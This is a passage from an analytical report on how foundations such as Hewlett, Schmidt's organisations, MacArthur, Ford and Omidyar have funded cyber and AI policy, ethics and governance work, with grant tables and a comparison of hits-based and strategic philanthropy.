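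The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative began in 2014 as a $20 million programme, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. In November 2017, the board renewed it a year early at $10 million a year, a decision the foundation attributed to major data breaches and growing threats to democratic institutions in the West. By the time the initiative ended in 2023, Hewlett had spent $163.6 million on it, with $157 million going to 344 grants and the rest to contracts.

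The first of Hewlett's three lines of work on cyber policy was to build strong institutions. In November 2014, it gave $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, for new cyber policy programmes, as reported in Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford* (2014). Hewlett later replaced its small grants to many think tanks with larger, longer and more flexible grants to a few. These "anchor" think tanks included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the R Street Institute, the CyberPeace Institute and CSET.

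Hewlett's second aim was to train people, and it relied on universities for much of this too. In 2022 and 2023 it gave $5 million to $6 million each to Florida A&M University, Florida International University, Spelman College and Turtle Mountain Community College, partly to bring more minority students into the field. These four schools and MIT, Stanford and Berkeley received at least $65 million in total, more than two-fifths of all the grant money.

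A degree programme gets expertise into government more slowly than the fellowships Open Philanthropy paid for, because the graduates still have to find jobs there. Informing Change found that demand for graduates with cyber policy expertise was still low. But a university can keep training people long after the donor stops funding it.

Hewlett spent a smaller share of the money on what it called translation, which meant explaining technical matters clearly to policymakers and the public. For example, it helped pay to train journalists to report on cybersecurity accurately.

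Like Open Philanthropy with its grants to CSET, Hewlett was betting that better-informed people would give better advice. But Hewlett did not have one particular catastrophe in mind, and it funded work across the whole field rather than campaigns for specific policies. This makes its success hard to measure, and the foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concedes that outside events also increased interest in cyber policy.

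### From cyber policy to AI

CSET received the largest of the Cyber Initiative's dated AI grants. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2019) records $2 million for CyberAI, a new CSET programme on AI, cybersecurity and geopolitics. Its researchers planned to study how AI could help attackers and defenders, and how cyber operations could cause accidents. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, led the project, according to CSET (2019).

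The renewal added $3 million (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*, 2022). The research plan now included disinformation, how AI tools for cybersecurity can fail, and how other countries' AI and cyber programmes affect strategic stability, meaning how far rival powers can avoid being drawn into war.

Hewlett's two grants to CSET totaled about a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy committed to it in its first three years. CSET was already an AI think tank before Hewlett funded it, so the grants added cybersecurity to its existing AI work.

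UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) is a better example of a cyber group that took up AI. By the time of its annual report *An Eye on the Future* (2023), it had an AI Security Initiative and an AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students. Hewlett gave the centre general support, recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *UC Berkeley* (2023). Donors with AI programmes paid for specific AI projects, which appear in Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2021), Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* (2024) and the Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley*.

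| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Hewlett | CSET | $2,000,000 over two years | CyberAI |
| July 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | $25,000 | AI standards |
| March 2022 | Hewlett | CSET | $3,000,000 over three years | CyberAI |
| May 2023 | Hewlett | CLTC | $300,000 over one year | The centre's general work |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | CLTC | $200,000 | Frameworks for managing AI risk, and analysis of AI standards |
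| Undated | Future of Life Institute | Berkeley | $600,000 | AI Policy Hub, which CLTC shares with another Berkeley group |

The three grants from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute total $825,000, compared with the $15 million that Hewlett gave Berkeley in 2014. Donors worried about catastrophe could pay for AI standards work at Berkeley without first setting up a centre. They might well have found somebody else to do the work, but few universities in 2021 would have had an existing group experienced in both technology and policy.

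In 2014, Hewlett also gave more than $2.2 million to think tanks including CNAS, RAND and Carnegie. Open Philanthropy later funded AI work at CNAS and RAND. Hewlett's early grants may have helped them build up technical staff, but RAND had advised the military on technology for decades and would probably have taken up AI anyway.

### Hewlett's new programme in 2026

Hewlett returned to the subject in July 2026. At the Aspen Security Forum, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which aims to provide $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It has three priorities:

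- To protect power grids, water systems, hospitals and other essential systems from threats that AI makes possible.
- To reduce the security risks of AI and other fast-moving technologies, starting with biotechnology and quantum computing.
- To help American states, allied governments and others develop rules for emerging technologies, while supporting American leadership.

Hewlett had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February and planned another $10 million for the rest of the year. One of the early grants was $2.5 million for a Tech Futures Lab at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Hoover says the lab will try to anticipate strategic surprises from new technology and help the United States prepare for them.

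Like the Cyber Initiative, the new initiative has a fixed term, supports universities and think tanks, and plans to bring together people from government, industry and civil society who rarely talk to each other. Eli Sugarman, a former director of the Cyber Initiative, is leading the new one in its start-up phase. Its budget of about $20 million a year is somewhat larger than the Cyber Initiative's average of $16 million, before adjusting for inflation.

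The main change is that Hewlett now starts from particular problems. Under the Cyber Initiative, it funded experts and let them choose their subjects, while through the new programme it seeks "near-term, creative solutions" to security challenges. Only the third priority is mainly about governance, so not all of the $100 million is funding for AI governance research.

Hewlett's president, Amber Miller, describes progress and safety as "natural complements". That is easy to accept for hospital cybersecurity, since a hospital that can resist attacks can also use new technology with more confidence. But when a developer wants to release a dangerous AI model before anyone has tested it properly, a regulator may have to choose between speed and safety, and a funder that also wants American leadership may not welcome a long delay.

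### Where Schmidt's money goes

From 2018 to 2021, Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, a congressional commission whose members included Jason Matheny. He and his wife Wendy have funded work on AI through several organisations with quite different purposes.

| Organisation or programme | Year it began | What it pays for | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050, launched by Schmidt Futures and now part of Schmidt Sciences | 2022 | Awards to individual researchers | Technical science, economics, ethics and some governance |
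| AI Safety Science, at Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | Methods for testing AI models | Technical science |
| Schmidt programme at Yale University | 2021 | The study of AI and national power | Governance research |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | 2021 | Its own policy recommendations | Policy analysis and advocacy |

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative that backs promising people, in 2017. When it launched AI2050 in February 2022, the couple committed $125 million to the programme over five years. James Manyika, who co-chairs AI2050 with Eric Schmidt, asks researchers to imagine that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work out which problems people must have solved to get there. According to Schmidt Sciences, researchers cannot apply to AI2050 because it uses closed nominations.

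*Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) lists ten problems. Three concern the abilities, reliability and control of AI systems. The two most clearly about governance concern competition and cooperation between countries and companies, and the ability of public institutions to keep up with AI. The others include using AI against disease and climate change, and deciding what people should do with their lives if they no longer need to work.

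The fellows are just as varied. The first five senior fellows included Daniela Rus of MIT, who develops brain-inspired algorithms, and John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford. In 2023 AI2050 chose Gillian Hadfield, then the director of an institute on technology and society at the University of Toronto, as a senior fellow, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gillian Hadfield named one of seven AI2050 senior fellows by Schmidt Futures*. So AI2050 funds some governance scholars, but the $125 million is not a good measure of how much it spends on them.

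Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that the couple founded in 2024, is more clearly a science funder. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced $10 million for 27 projects on ways of testing large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, or about $370,000 per project on average. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who has worked on safety, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

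Regulators could use some of these tests, so Reuel and colleagues might count the research as technical AI governance, but Schmidt Sciences chose the projects for their science. Cummings (2026), in *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research*, says a later call for proposals, with some grants of more than $5 million, sought scientific work and "not policy analysis", so a lawyer studying who should be liable when a model fails a test would have to look elsewhere for funding.

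The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) works on policy directly. Schmidt set it up in October 2021, when the AI commission finished. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team behind the commission's 756-page report would continue its work there with his money. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) lists former defence officials from both parties on the first board, including Michèle Flournoy, whose report on testing military AI had been funded by Open Philanthropy.

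SCSP is legally a private foundation, but it describes its job as making recommendations rather than grants. It is modeled on a 1950s project in which Nelson Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger gathered experts to plan an American revival during the Cold War. SCSP's stated aim, in *The Special Competitive Studies Project*, is for America to "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". Its analysts can disagree about how to win, but one who thought the competition itself was the main danger would not fit in easily.

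### The case for democratic leadership

The argument behind SCSP is roughly that AI will change military power, the economy and society, so the countries that lead in it will have a great deal of influence over how everyone else uses it. On this view, China's government could use that influence to spread surveillance and censorship, so democratic countries have to stay ahead. They cannot leave this entirely to companies, which have no duty to pursue a national strategy. SCSP quotes Schmidt as saying that the American government "cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help".

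This argument has some merit. China can build surveillance systems whether or not other countries do, and a democracy without leading AI companies would find it harder to set rules that matter. The argument also gives officials a reason to care about AI policy, which abstract warnings about the long-term future often do not.

But a democratic government can misuse surveillance too, and, as Richard Danzig argued, superiority is not the same as security. SCSP calls 2025 to 2030 "the critical window", which makes the problem worse. If officials in both Washington and Beijing believe that a few years will settle everything, they will find it very hard to delay a system for more testing.

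Schmidt has helped to fund work on this danger. Manyika includes races that sacrifice safety among the problems for AI2050 to solve, along with AI treaties whose terms each side can verify. A supporter of SCSP could reply that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful and more power to negotiate such a treaty. That reply assumes that a country that had raced to get ahead would then slow down, and SCSP's talk of winning gives little reason to expect that.

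### Investments and government staff

Critics also object that Schmidt stands to gain from the policies he recommends. CNBC counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and organisations linked to him while he chaired the AI commission, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The Denver Gazette's *Former Google CEO held stakes in AI companies while consulting federal government* lists Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight, as one of the companies. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules.

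Schmidt could have a conflict of interest without breaking a rule, because public spending on AI tends to help AI companies, including the ones he owns shares in. This is not evidence that he holds his views for the money. Plenty of officials with no AI investments share his worries about China, and somebody who sincerely believes that AI will transform the economy will probably invest in it. But when the same person invests in an industry, advises the government on it and funds a think tank about it, outsiders cannot easily separate the motives.

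The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, makes a different complaint. Its *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund in 2019, while he was publicly warning about Chinese AI. According to Quartz, the money went through a feeder fund to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group whose holdings include AI companies. The investment looks inconsistent with his warnings, but it also weakens the idea that his investments dictate his policy views, since a successful American campaign against Chinese AI could cost him money. Only a small share of the $17 million may have reached AI companies.

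The more serious dispute is over who pays government staff. US law lets federal agencies borrow people from outside government while someone else pays their salaries. In a letter to the White House science office, the Republican senator Grassley (2023) cited Politico reports that Schmidt had helped to pay more than two dozen Biden administration officials this way. Schmidt Futures reportedly could not pay them directly because it was a company rather than a charity. It instead gave money to the Day One Project, a programme of the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, which placed fellows in government and paid them.

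One case involved Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. In an internal email from August 2021, an official at the science office wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Aidinoff spent six weeks at the office as a fellow and then became its acting chief of staff. According to The Washington Times (2022), the office was studying possible AI regulation. Grassley pointed out that Schmidt had invested in several AI companies, including the defence contractor Rebellion Defense.

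People inside the office had objected too. Its general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint about the possible conflicts of interest, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that these ties added to Schmidt's already significant influence over American AI policy.

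Schmidt's spokesperson defended the funding as public service, saying that Schmidt Futures was creating "the largest pipeline of exceptional talent" and giving people the chance to serve others (Schwerha, 2022). The White House told Politico that there was nothing unusual about its ties to Schmidt, according to *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office* in Becker's Hospital Review.

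Schmidt Futures was also only one of more than 20 funders of the Day One Project, and many of the fellows worked on subjects such as energy, the environment and economics. These facts weaken the idea that Schmidt had paid for an AI policy team of his own, but they don't address Wallace's concern that the office's responsibilities overlapped with Schmidt's investments. Grassley asked the office for its agreements with the fellows and its correspondence with Schmidt Futures, but he did not identify any decision a fellow had made in favour of one of Schmidt's companies.

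## The foundations that funded ethics, rights and the public interest

Hewlett also joined donors who worried less about cyber defence or China than about what AI was already doing to people seeking a loan, a job or bail. In January 2017 it contributed to the new Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The other donors included the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife, Pam. The MacArthur and Ford foundations made their own grants out of similar concerns.

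### The case for starting with present harms

By 2017 AI systems influenced which news people saw and which loans they qualified for, often without their knowledge. In Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), which announced the fund, Hoffman warned that the data and code behind such decisions "can be largely invisible". If software refuses someone a loan, for example, even the bank officer may not know why. Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, feared that handing judgement to machines "decouples big decisions from human understanding and accountability".

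The donors also cared about who chooses the values that an AI system follows. Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen, said that "even algorithms have parents", meaning that developers pass on their values to what they build. The donors wanted lawyers, social scientists, faith leaders and others to take part so that engineers and companies would not be the only ones choosing those values.

Later programmes put more weight on the people whom AI harms. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, a joint announcement from 2026, the communities closest to AI's effects "often hold the clearest vision" of what a fairer future requires. That may overstate their insight a little, but a tenant wrongly rejected by a screening program can notice an error that its developer never thought to measure.

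Delaying regulation can also do harm. In Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, Laleh Ispahani, who ran the foundations' American programme, said the failure to regulate social media had led to harms "from children's safety to the erosion of democracy". She expected AI to do more damage, and gave the example of racially biased risk scores that needlessly keep people in prison.

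This approach also gives a funder better evidence. A researcher can compare a risk score's predictions with what defendants later did, whereas Open Philanthropy has to judge its grants by their effect on a technology that does not exist yet. There is also less uncertainty about whether a grant does good or harm, since few people doubt that jailing someone because of a faulty score is bad. Some uncertainty remains, because a judge who stops using the score might be more biased than the software.

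### The 2017 fund

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund started with $27 million in commitments. Hoffman and Omidyar Network promised $10 million each, Knight $5 million, and Hewlett and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. Hoffman had also joined Elon Musk and others in creating OpenAI a little over a year earlier (Johnson, 2017, *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics*). He was therefore funding both AI development and the study of its effects.

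The Miami Foundation acted as fiscal sponsor. The Berkman Klein Center and the Media Lab, a research laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the fund's "anchor" institutions. They were to sit with the main donors on the board that distributed the money. This gave the board expertise, but it also let the two largest recipients influence how much the others received.

The fund committed $7.6 million in its first round, later in 2017, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. The anchors received $5.9 million of this to work on media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. The table gives their plans and the total each eventually received from the fund. The totals come from Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), *Ethics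 and governance of AI evaluation report*.

| Recipient | Plans in 2017 | Total from the fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Bias, data collection and healthcare | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Rio de Janeiro | AI in Brazil and Latin America; a symposium on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | How to make AI decisions interpretable, as new European data law seemed to require | $252,291 |
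| Access Now, Brussels | Guidelines on data protection and users' rights | $200,000 |
| Data & Society, New York | The hidden human labour in AI systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | A conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

### What became of the fund

The fund stayed active until 2022 and gave $23.3 million to 39 grantees. Etulain and colleagues, whom the Miami Foundation hired to evaluate the fund, count only $26 million raised and don't include Pallotta among the donors, so his $1 million may never have arrived. The money that wasn't granted presumably paid for staff, administration and the evaluation.

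Tim Hwang, the fund's director, and the two anchors chose projects quickly and with little formal procedure, an approach the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset". The anchors received $14.5 million, or 62 per cent of the total. Another $8.1 million went to groups that Hwang and the anchors found through their own contacts. The fund awarded $750,000 through a 2019 open competition for projects on AI and the news.

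Etulain and colleagues report that academic institutions received 80 per cent of the money and that only six grantees were outside the United States. The donors had asked for the broadest possible set of voices, but only about 3 per cent of the grants were open to applicants without the right contacts. The evaluators suggest that future funds could limit how many grants go to any one type of organisation or country.

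Some of the smaller grants had the clearest effects. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 and hired a policy counsel. It credits the counsel with much of its campaign against government use of face surveillance, and eight cities and towns in the state passed bans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, received $235,000 and helped argue that defendants should be able to challenge software that links them to a crime through DNA. A court ordered the software's maker to show its code to the defence.

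Research also influenced practice. AI Now developed algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines how a system may affect people and accounts for its use. According to AI Now, the Canadian government proposed requiring them for all systems covered by a new federal standard on automated decisions. Amazon built a test for bias into its machine-learning service and credited a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, which had received $365,000.

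Ten grantees, about a quarter, linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. This figure comes mostly from the grantees' own accounts, and grantees tend to remember their successes. The evaluators interviewed 25 grantees, but only eight answered a written survey. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had a $250,000 grant and said its fellows had contributed to changes including Twitter's ban on political advertising. It acknowledged that direct attribution was difficult, and many other people were pressuring Twitter at the time.

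The donors had also made success hard to judge. The fund had no explicit theory of change until the evaluators reconstructed one near the end, so nobody had said in advance what the $27 million should achieve. Seven grantees, with 6 per cent of the money, reported nothing beyond their papers or prototypes. That share is small, but without an agreed goal it is hard to say whether the grantees did well or the standard was low.

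The fund's anchors, Harvard and MIT, were meant to work as partners, but the evaluators found no sustained collaboration between them and no official effort to bring the fund's projects together. Several offshoots did better. FAT ML grew from a small workshop into a major conference, now called FAccT. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, used $750,000 as seed money and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant.

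### MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network

MacArthur supported this kind of work before the joint fund existed. In 2014 it gave Data & Society, a New York research institute, $400,000 to study "intelligent systems", which it described as software that exercises judgement and control in place of human managers. MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists 14 grants between 2014 and 2024, totalling $4.76 million. More than two-thirds of this was general support, so Data & Society could change its subjects as the technology changed. The wider programme's stated goal was to advance "equity and justice", and it made grants by invitation only, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*.

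The Ford Foundation also began with Data & Society. Its grant *To develop collaborations among civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers* (2014) provided $100,000 for work on how new uses of data affect criminal justice, jobs, housing and other areas. Ford first supported AI Now through *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program* (2019), and then through *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research* (2022). It later made two larger grants, *General support for AI Now’s research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) and *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025).

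The next table lists the main grants to the two institutes, including one recorded in the Hewlett Foundation's *Data & Society* (2023) and two that the MacArthur Foundation announced in February 2026.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $400,000 | "Intelligent systems" |
| 2014 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $875,000 | Privacy and trust in young people's learning |
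| November 2014 | Ford | Data & Society | $100,000 | Data and civil rights |
| 2016 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $400,000 | General support |
| 2018 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $600,000 | General support |
| August 2019 | Ford | AI Now | $250,000 | AI's effects on rights and liberties |
| 2020 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $900,000 | General support |
| April 2022 | Ford | AI Now | $170,000 | Ethical use and regulation of AI |
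| July 2023 | Hewlett | Data & Society | $600,000 | General support |
| 2024 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $1,400,000 | General support |
| November 2025 | Ford | AI Now | $1,015,000 | General support and strengthening the institute |
| November 2025 | Ford | AI Now | $367,500 | General support |
| February 2026 | MacArthur | AI Now | $2,000,000 | National security and AI |
| February 2026 | MacArthur | Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |

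In 2019 Ford said it was funding AI Now to research AI's impact on rights and liberties. By 2025 it described the subject of that research as "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". In Ford Foundation's *Make It Count*, Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, explains the concern with power by saying that building AI takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and that very few companies have both. If she is right, removing the bias from one company's product would leave most of the problem in place.

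Some of MacArthur's grants had little to do with research. The foundation gave $570,000 between 2020 and 2023 to AI for the People, a communications firm that tells the public about the harm technology has done to Black people.

Omidyar Network has given much of its support through joint funds. It calls itself a philanthropic investment firm and backs nonprofits as well as companies. According to Johnson, one of those companies was Koko, which used AI to add empathy to digital assistants. Omidyar's philanthropy is hard to trace because it is also spread over several related organisations. For example, the fund's evaluators credit the $10 million from 2017 to Luminate, another organisation that the Omidyar Group founded.

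### Ten foundations and $200 million

In November 2023, ten foundations announced a joint initiative on AI and the public interest. The members were:

- Democracy Fund
- Ford Foundation
- Heising-Simons Foundation
- Kapor Foundation
- MacArthur Foundation
- Mozilla Foundation
- Omidyar Network
- Open Society Foundations
- David and Lucile Packard Foundation
- Wallace Global Fund

Hewlett was not a member, although it had made its grant to Data & Society four months earlier.

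The foundations promised to align their grants with each other, but each kept control of its own money. A researcher looking for funding in December 2023 would still have had to approach them one by one. MacArthur Foundation wrote that the members were "already investing more than $200 million" in their priorities and planned further coordinated action. Open Society Foundations likewise wrote that they had $200 million invested in the field. Headlines about the foundations pooling $200 million made this sound like a new fund.

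It is hard to tell how much the announcement added. Neither foundation explained which grants made up the $200 million or which years they covered. The five priorities were democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI companies, and international rules. Innovation in the public interest could include computer science education and tools that improve people's lives, so the total probably covers a lot besides governance research. If the members would have made the same grants anyway, the announcement's main effect was better coordination.

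The priorities came from Vice President Kamala Harris, whom the foundations thanked for her leadership. Working with the White House may have made officials more willing to listen to the foundations' grantees, but it also tied the plan to an administration that left office 14 months later.

### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund pools its donors' money and regrants it to public interest groups across Europe. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million from 18 funders in a year and a half. It had awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries.

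Pooling suits donors who want to support work in Europe but lack the staff to find small groups in 27 countries. Eli Sugarman, who now leads Hewlett's new technology programme, said taking part had helped Hewlett understand global trends and how Europe fits into its AI grants. The AI Collaborative, another part of the Omidyar Group, is also a member.

The fund's grantees do a lot of campaigning. The fund credits them with defending legal protections against discrimination, social scoring and biometric surveillance, winning safety measures for children who use chatbots, and slowing the spread of data centres. These are the fund's own claims, and many officials, companies and unfunded campaigners took part in the same disputes. The grantees may still have mattered a good deal, since companies can afford far more lobbyists than a small digital-rights group.

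### Humanity AI

The MacArthur Foundation and nine partners launched Humanity AI in 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. Five of the partners (Ford, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard) had joined MacArthur in the 2023 initiative, and the other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Mellon and Doris Duke are well known for supporting the arts, which may help explain why the programme covers humanities and culture along with democracy, education, work and security.

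Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for Humanity AI, but the members also count grants they make separately toward the $500 million. In February 2026, for example, MacArthur announced $10 million of its own grants in support of the initiative, including $2 million each to the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and AI Now. The $500 million is therefore ambiguous in some of the same ways as the earlier $200 million, though this time the members described the money as new.

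The first pooled grants came in May 2026. Ford announced more than $18 million, but $10 million of that was for an open call planned for the summer. The other $8 million went to the projects in this table.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society, leading AI Civics | $3,000,000 | Giving communities a voice in how AI is built and used, starting with meetings in libraries |
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government |
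| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and civil liberties |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | Research led by communities |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art, technology and collective memory |
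| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Joint research by academics, civil society, industry and the media |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and support for journalists who cover AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies to account for their economic effects |

Several of these grants pay for journalism, public meetings or the arts, so counting them all as research would overstate research spending. The same groups often receive support. Ford, MacArthur and Humanity AI awarded AI Now about $3.9 million between November 2025 and May 2026. Long-term support can make a group much better at its work, but new groups may depend heavily on the open call.

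The grant to the Partnership on AI is a little surprising. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft created the Partnership in 2016, yet MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said at Humanity AI's launch that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". Access Now, one of the 2017 fund's first grantees, left the Partnership in 2020 because it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. Humanity AI's funders evidently still see value in a place where companies and their critics can meet.

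### Does this money neglect severe future risks?

Anyone who accepts Holden Karnofsky's argument about transformative AI will think these programmes have the wrong priorities, and that a $500 million programme on AI and humanity should spend some of its money on catastrophic risk. Humanity AI's launch announcement mentions national security, but its examples of security problems are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. The future harms Ispahani named in 2023 were economic upheaval and lost jobs, which Karnofsky had ranked below catastrophe.

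A small part of the money went to researchers who study more distant risks. The 2017 fund gave GovAI $250,000, which paid for work on AI experts' opinions and forecasts and for a survey of the public. The Leverhulme Centre, whose remit includes the long-term safety of AI, also received a grant.

A supporter of the foundations could reply that holding today's systems to account builds the institutions needed to handle future risks. Ispahani came close to saying this when she said that by acting now "we can build accountability". If a government requires its agencies to assess each AI system before they use it, it will need officials who understand the assessments, companies will have to keep better records, and courts will have to decide what those companies may keep secret. A government with this experience would probably find it easier to introduce Luke Muehlhauser's 2023 proposals for reducing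 catastrophic risk, which included safety tests, incident reports and clearer liability.

This reply is partly right, but the institutions would have to do very different things. A court can release a defendant after someone exposes a faulty risk score, but nobody could undo a catastrophe. The checks would therefore have to come before a developer releases a system, and perhaps before it finishes training one. Officials would need to know how to test for dangerous abilities and how to stop thieves from copying a model, which a case about bail would not teach them. The face surveillance bans in Massachusetts limit how local governments may use a product, but give nobody authority over how a company develops it.

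The foundations could also leave catastrophic risk to other donors. The $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI in 2026 is roughly ten times what Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. Effective altruists favor neglected causes, and by that test the gap is a reason for Ford or MacArthur to spend its next dollar on something other than catastrophic risk. This argument would not persuade someone who thinks the risk of extinction outweighs everything else. But Ford's stated purpose is to reduce inequality and injustice, and work on scores that wrongly keep people in prison serves that purpose even if it never helps anyone control a more dangerous AI system.

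## Hits-based giving or strategic philanthropy

Funders who agree on the problem can choose grants very differently. The 2017 ethics fund did not state in advance what its $27 million should achieve. A strategic philanthropist would call that a basic mistake, because funders cannot direct grants towards a goal they have not stated. A hits-based funder might accept it if one of the 39 grantees later had a very large impact.

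### How a hits-based funder decides

Holden Karnofsky described hits-based giving in 2016, when he led Open Philanthropy. A funder using this approach compares grants by expected value, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy is of this kind.

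Karnofsky had several reasons to think that risky grants would often be better than safer ones. Foundations do not have to please voters or shareholders, so they can support ideas that governments and companies avoid. Venture capitalists already make most of their money from a few investments. He also cited famous precedents, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because people are more likely to remember bold grants that worked than ones that failed. Karnofsky also noted that he had picked his examples for the size of their effects, without asking whether the effects were good.

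Suppose a small group wants to study whether governments should make AI companies report serious incidents. A hits-based programme officer applies Open Philanthropy's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. She then considers the best plausible case, in which a reporting rule gives officials early warning of a catastrophe, and the worst, in which a badly written rule leads companies to stop looking for problems. She talks to the best-informed people she can find, and if she thinks the group's leader is exceptional, she recommends a grant with few conditions.

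A hits-based funder does not need most experts to agree with her. Karnofsky argued that a compromise between many people is usually easy to defend but rarely leads to extraordinary success, and that an idea everyone likes probably already has funding. He extended this reasoning to conflicts of interest. Many of the people whose advice he valued most were friends from effective altruism, and he shared a house with some like-minded people. He wanted staff to disclose such ties and look for opposing views, but thought that excluding friends would mean missing too many good grants.

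Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later restatement, is somewhat more cautious. It still does not require consensus or strong evidence, but it rules out projects if staff cannot say what success would look like. Grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track their forecasts over time. Coefficient Giving also expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted, so long shots need not make up most of its portfolio.

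### How a strategic funder decides

Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, gives the fullest defence of strategic philanthropy in *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, an essay he wrote for a 2015 symposium at Stanford. In his account, donors choose a clear goal based on their interests and moral beliefs. They or their grantees find an evidence-based strategy for reaching it, and donors and grantees both monitor progress so that they can change course. Strategic philanthropy doesn't help donors choose between causes such as fighting malaria and supporting museums, whereas a hits-based funder compares causes as well as grants.

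A strategic funder interested in AI incidents might aim for a working national reporting system within five years. It would write down a theory of change in which the group it funds drafts a rule, officials adopt it, companies file reports, and an agency investigates them. The funder would look for evidence on each step, perhaps from reporting systems in aviation. It would agree with the group on indicators of progress, such as a briefing for the agency in the first year and a published draft rule by the third. If no official had read the group's study after a year, the funder might pay for more briefings or turn to state governments.

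All this costs money, and Brest thinks a funder should collect information only if someone is likely to use it. He also recognises that numbers can mislead. A staff member at the Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, told an interviewer that people remember a seven-to-one ratio of benefits to costs, however uncertain the estimates behind it.

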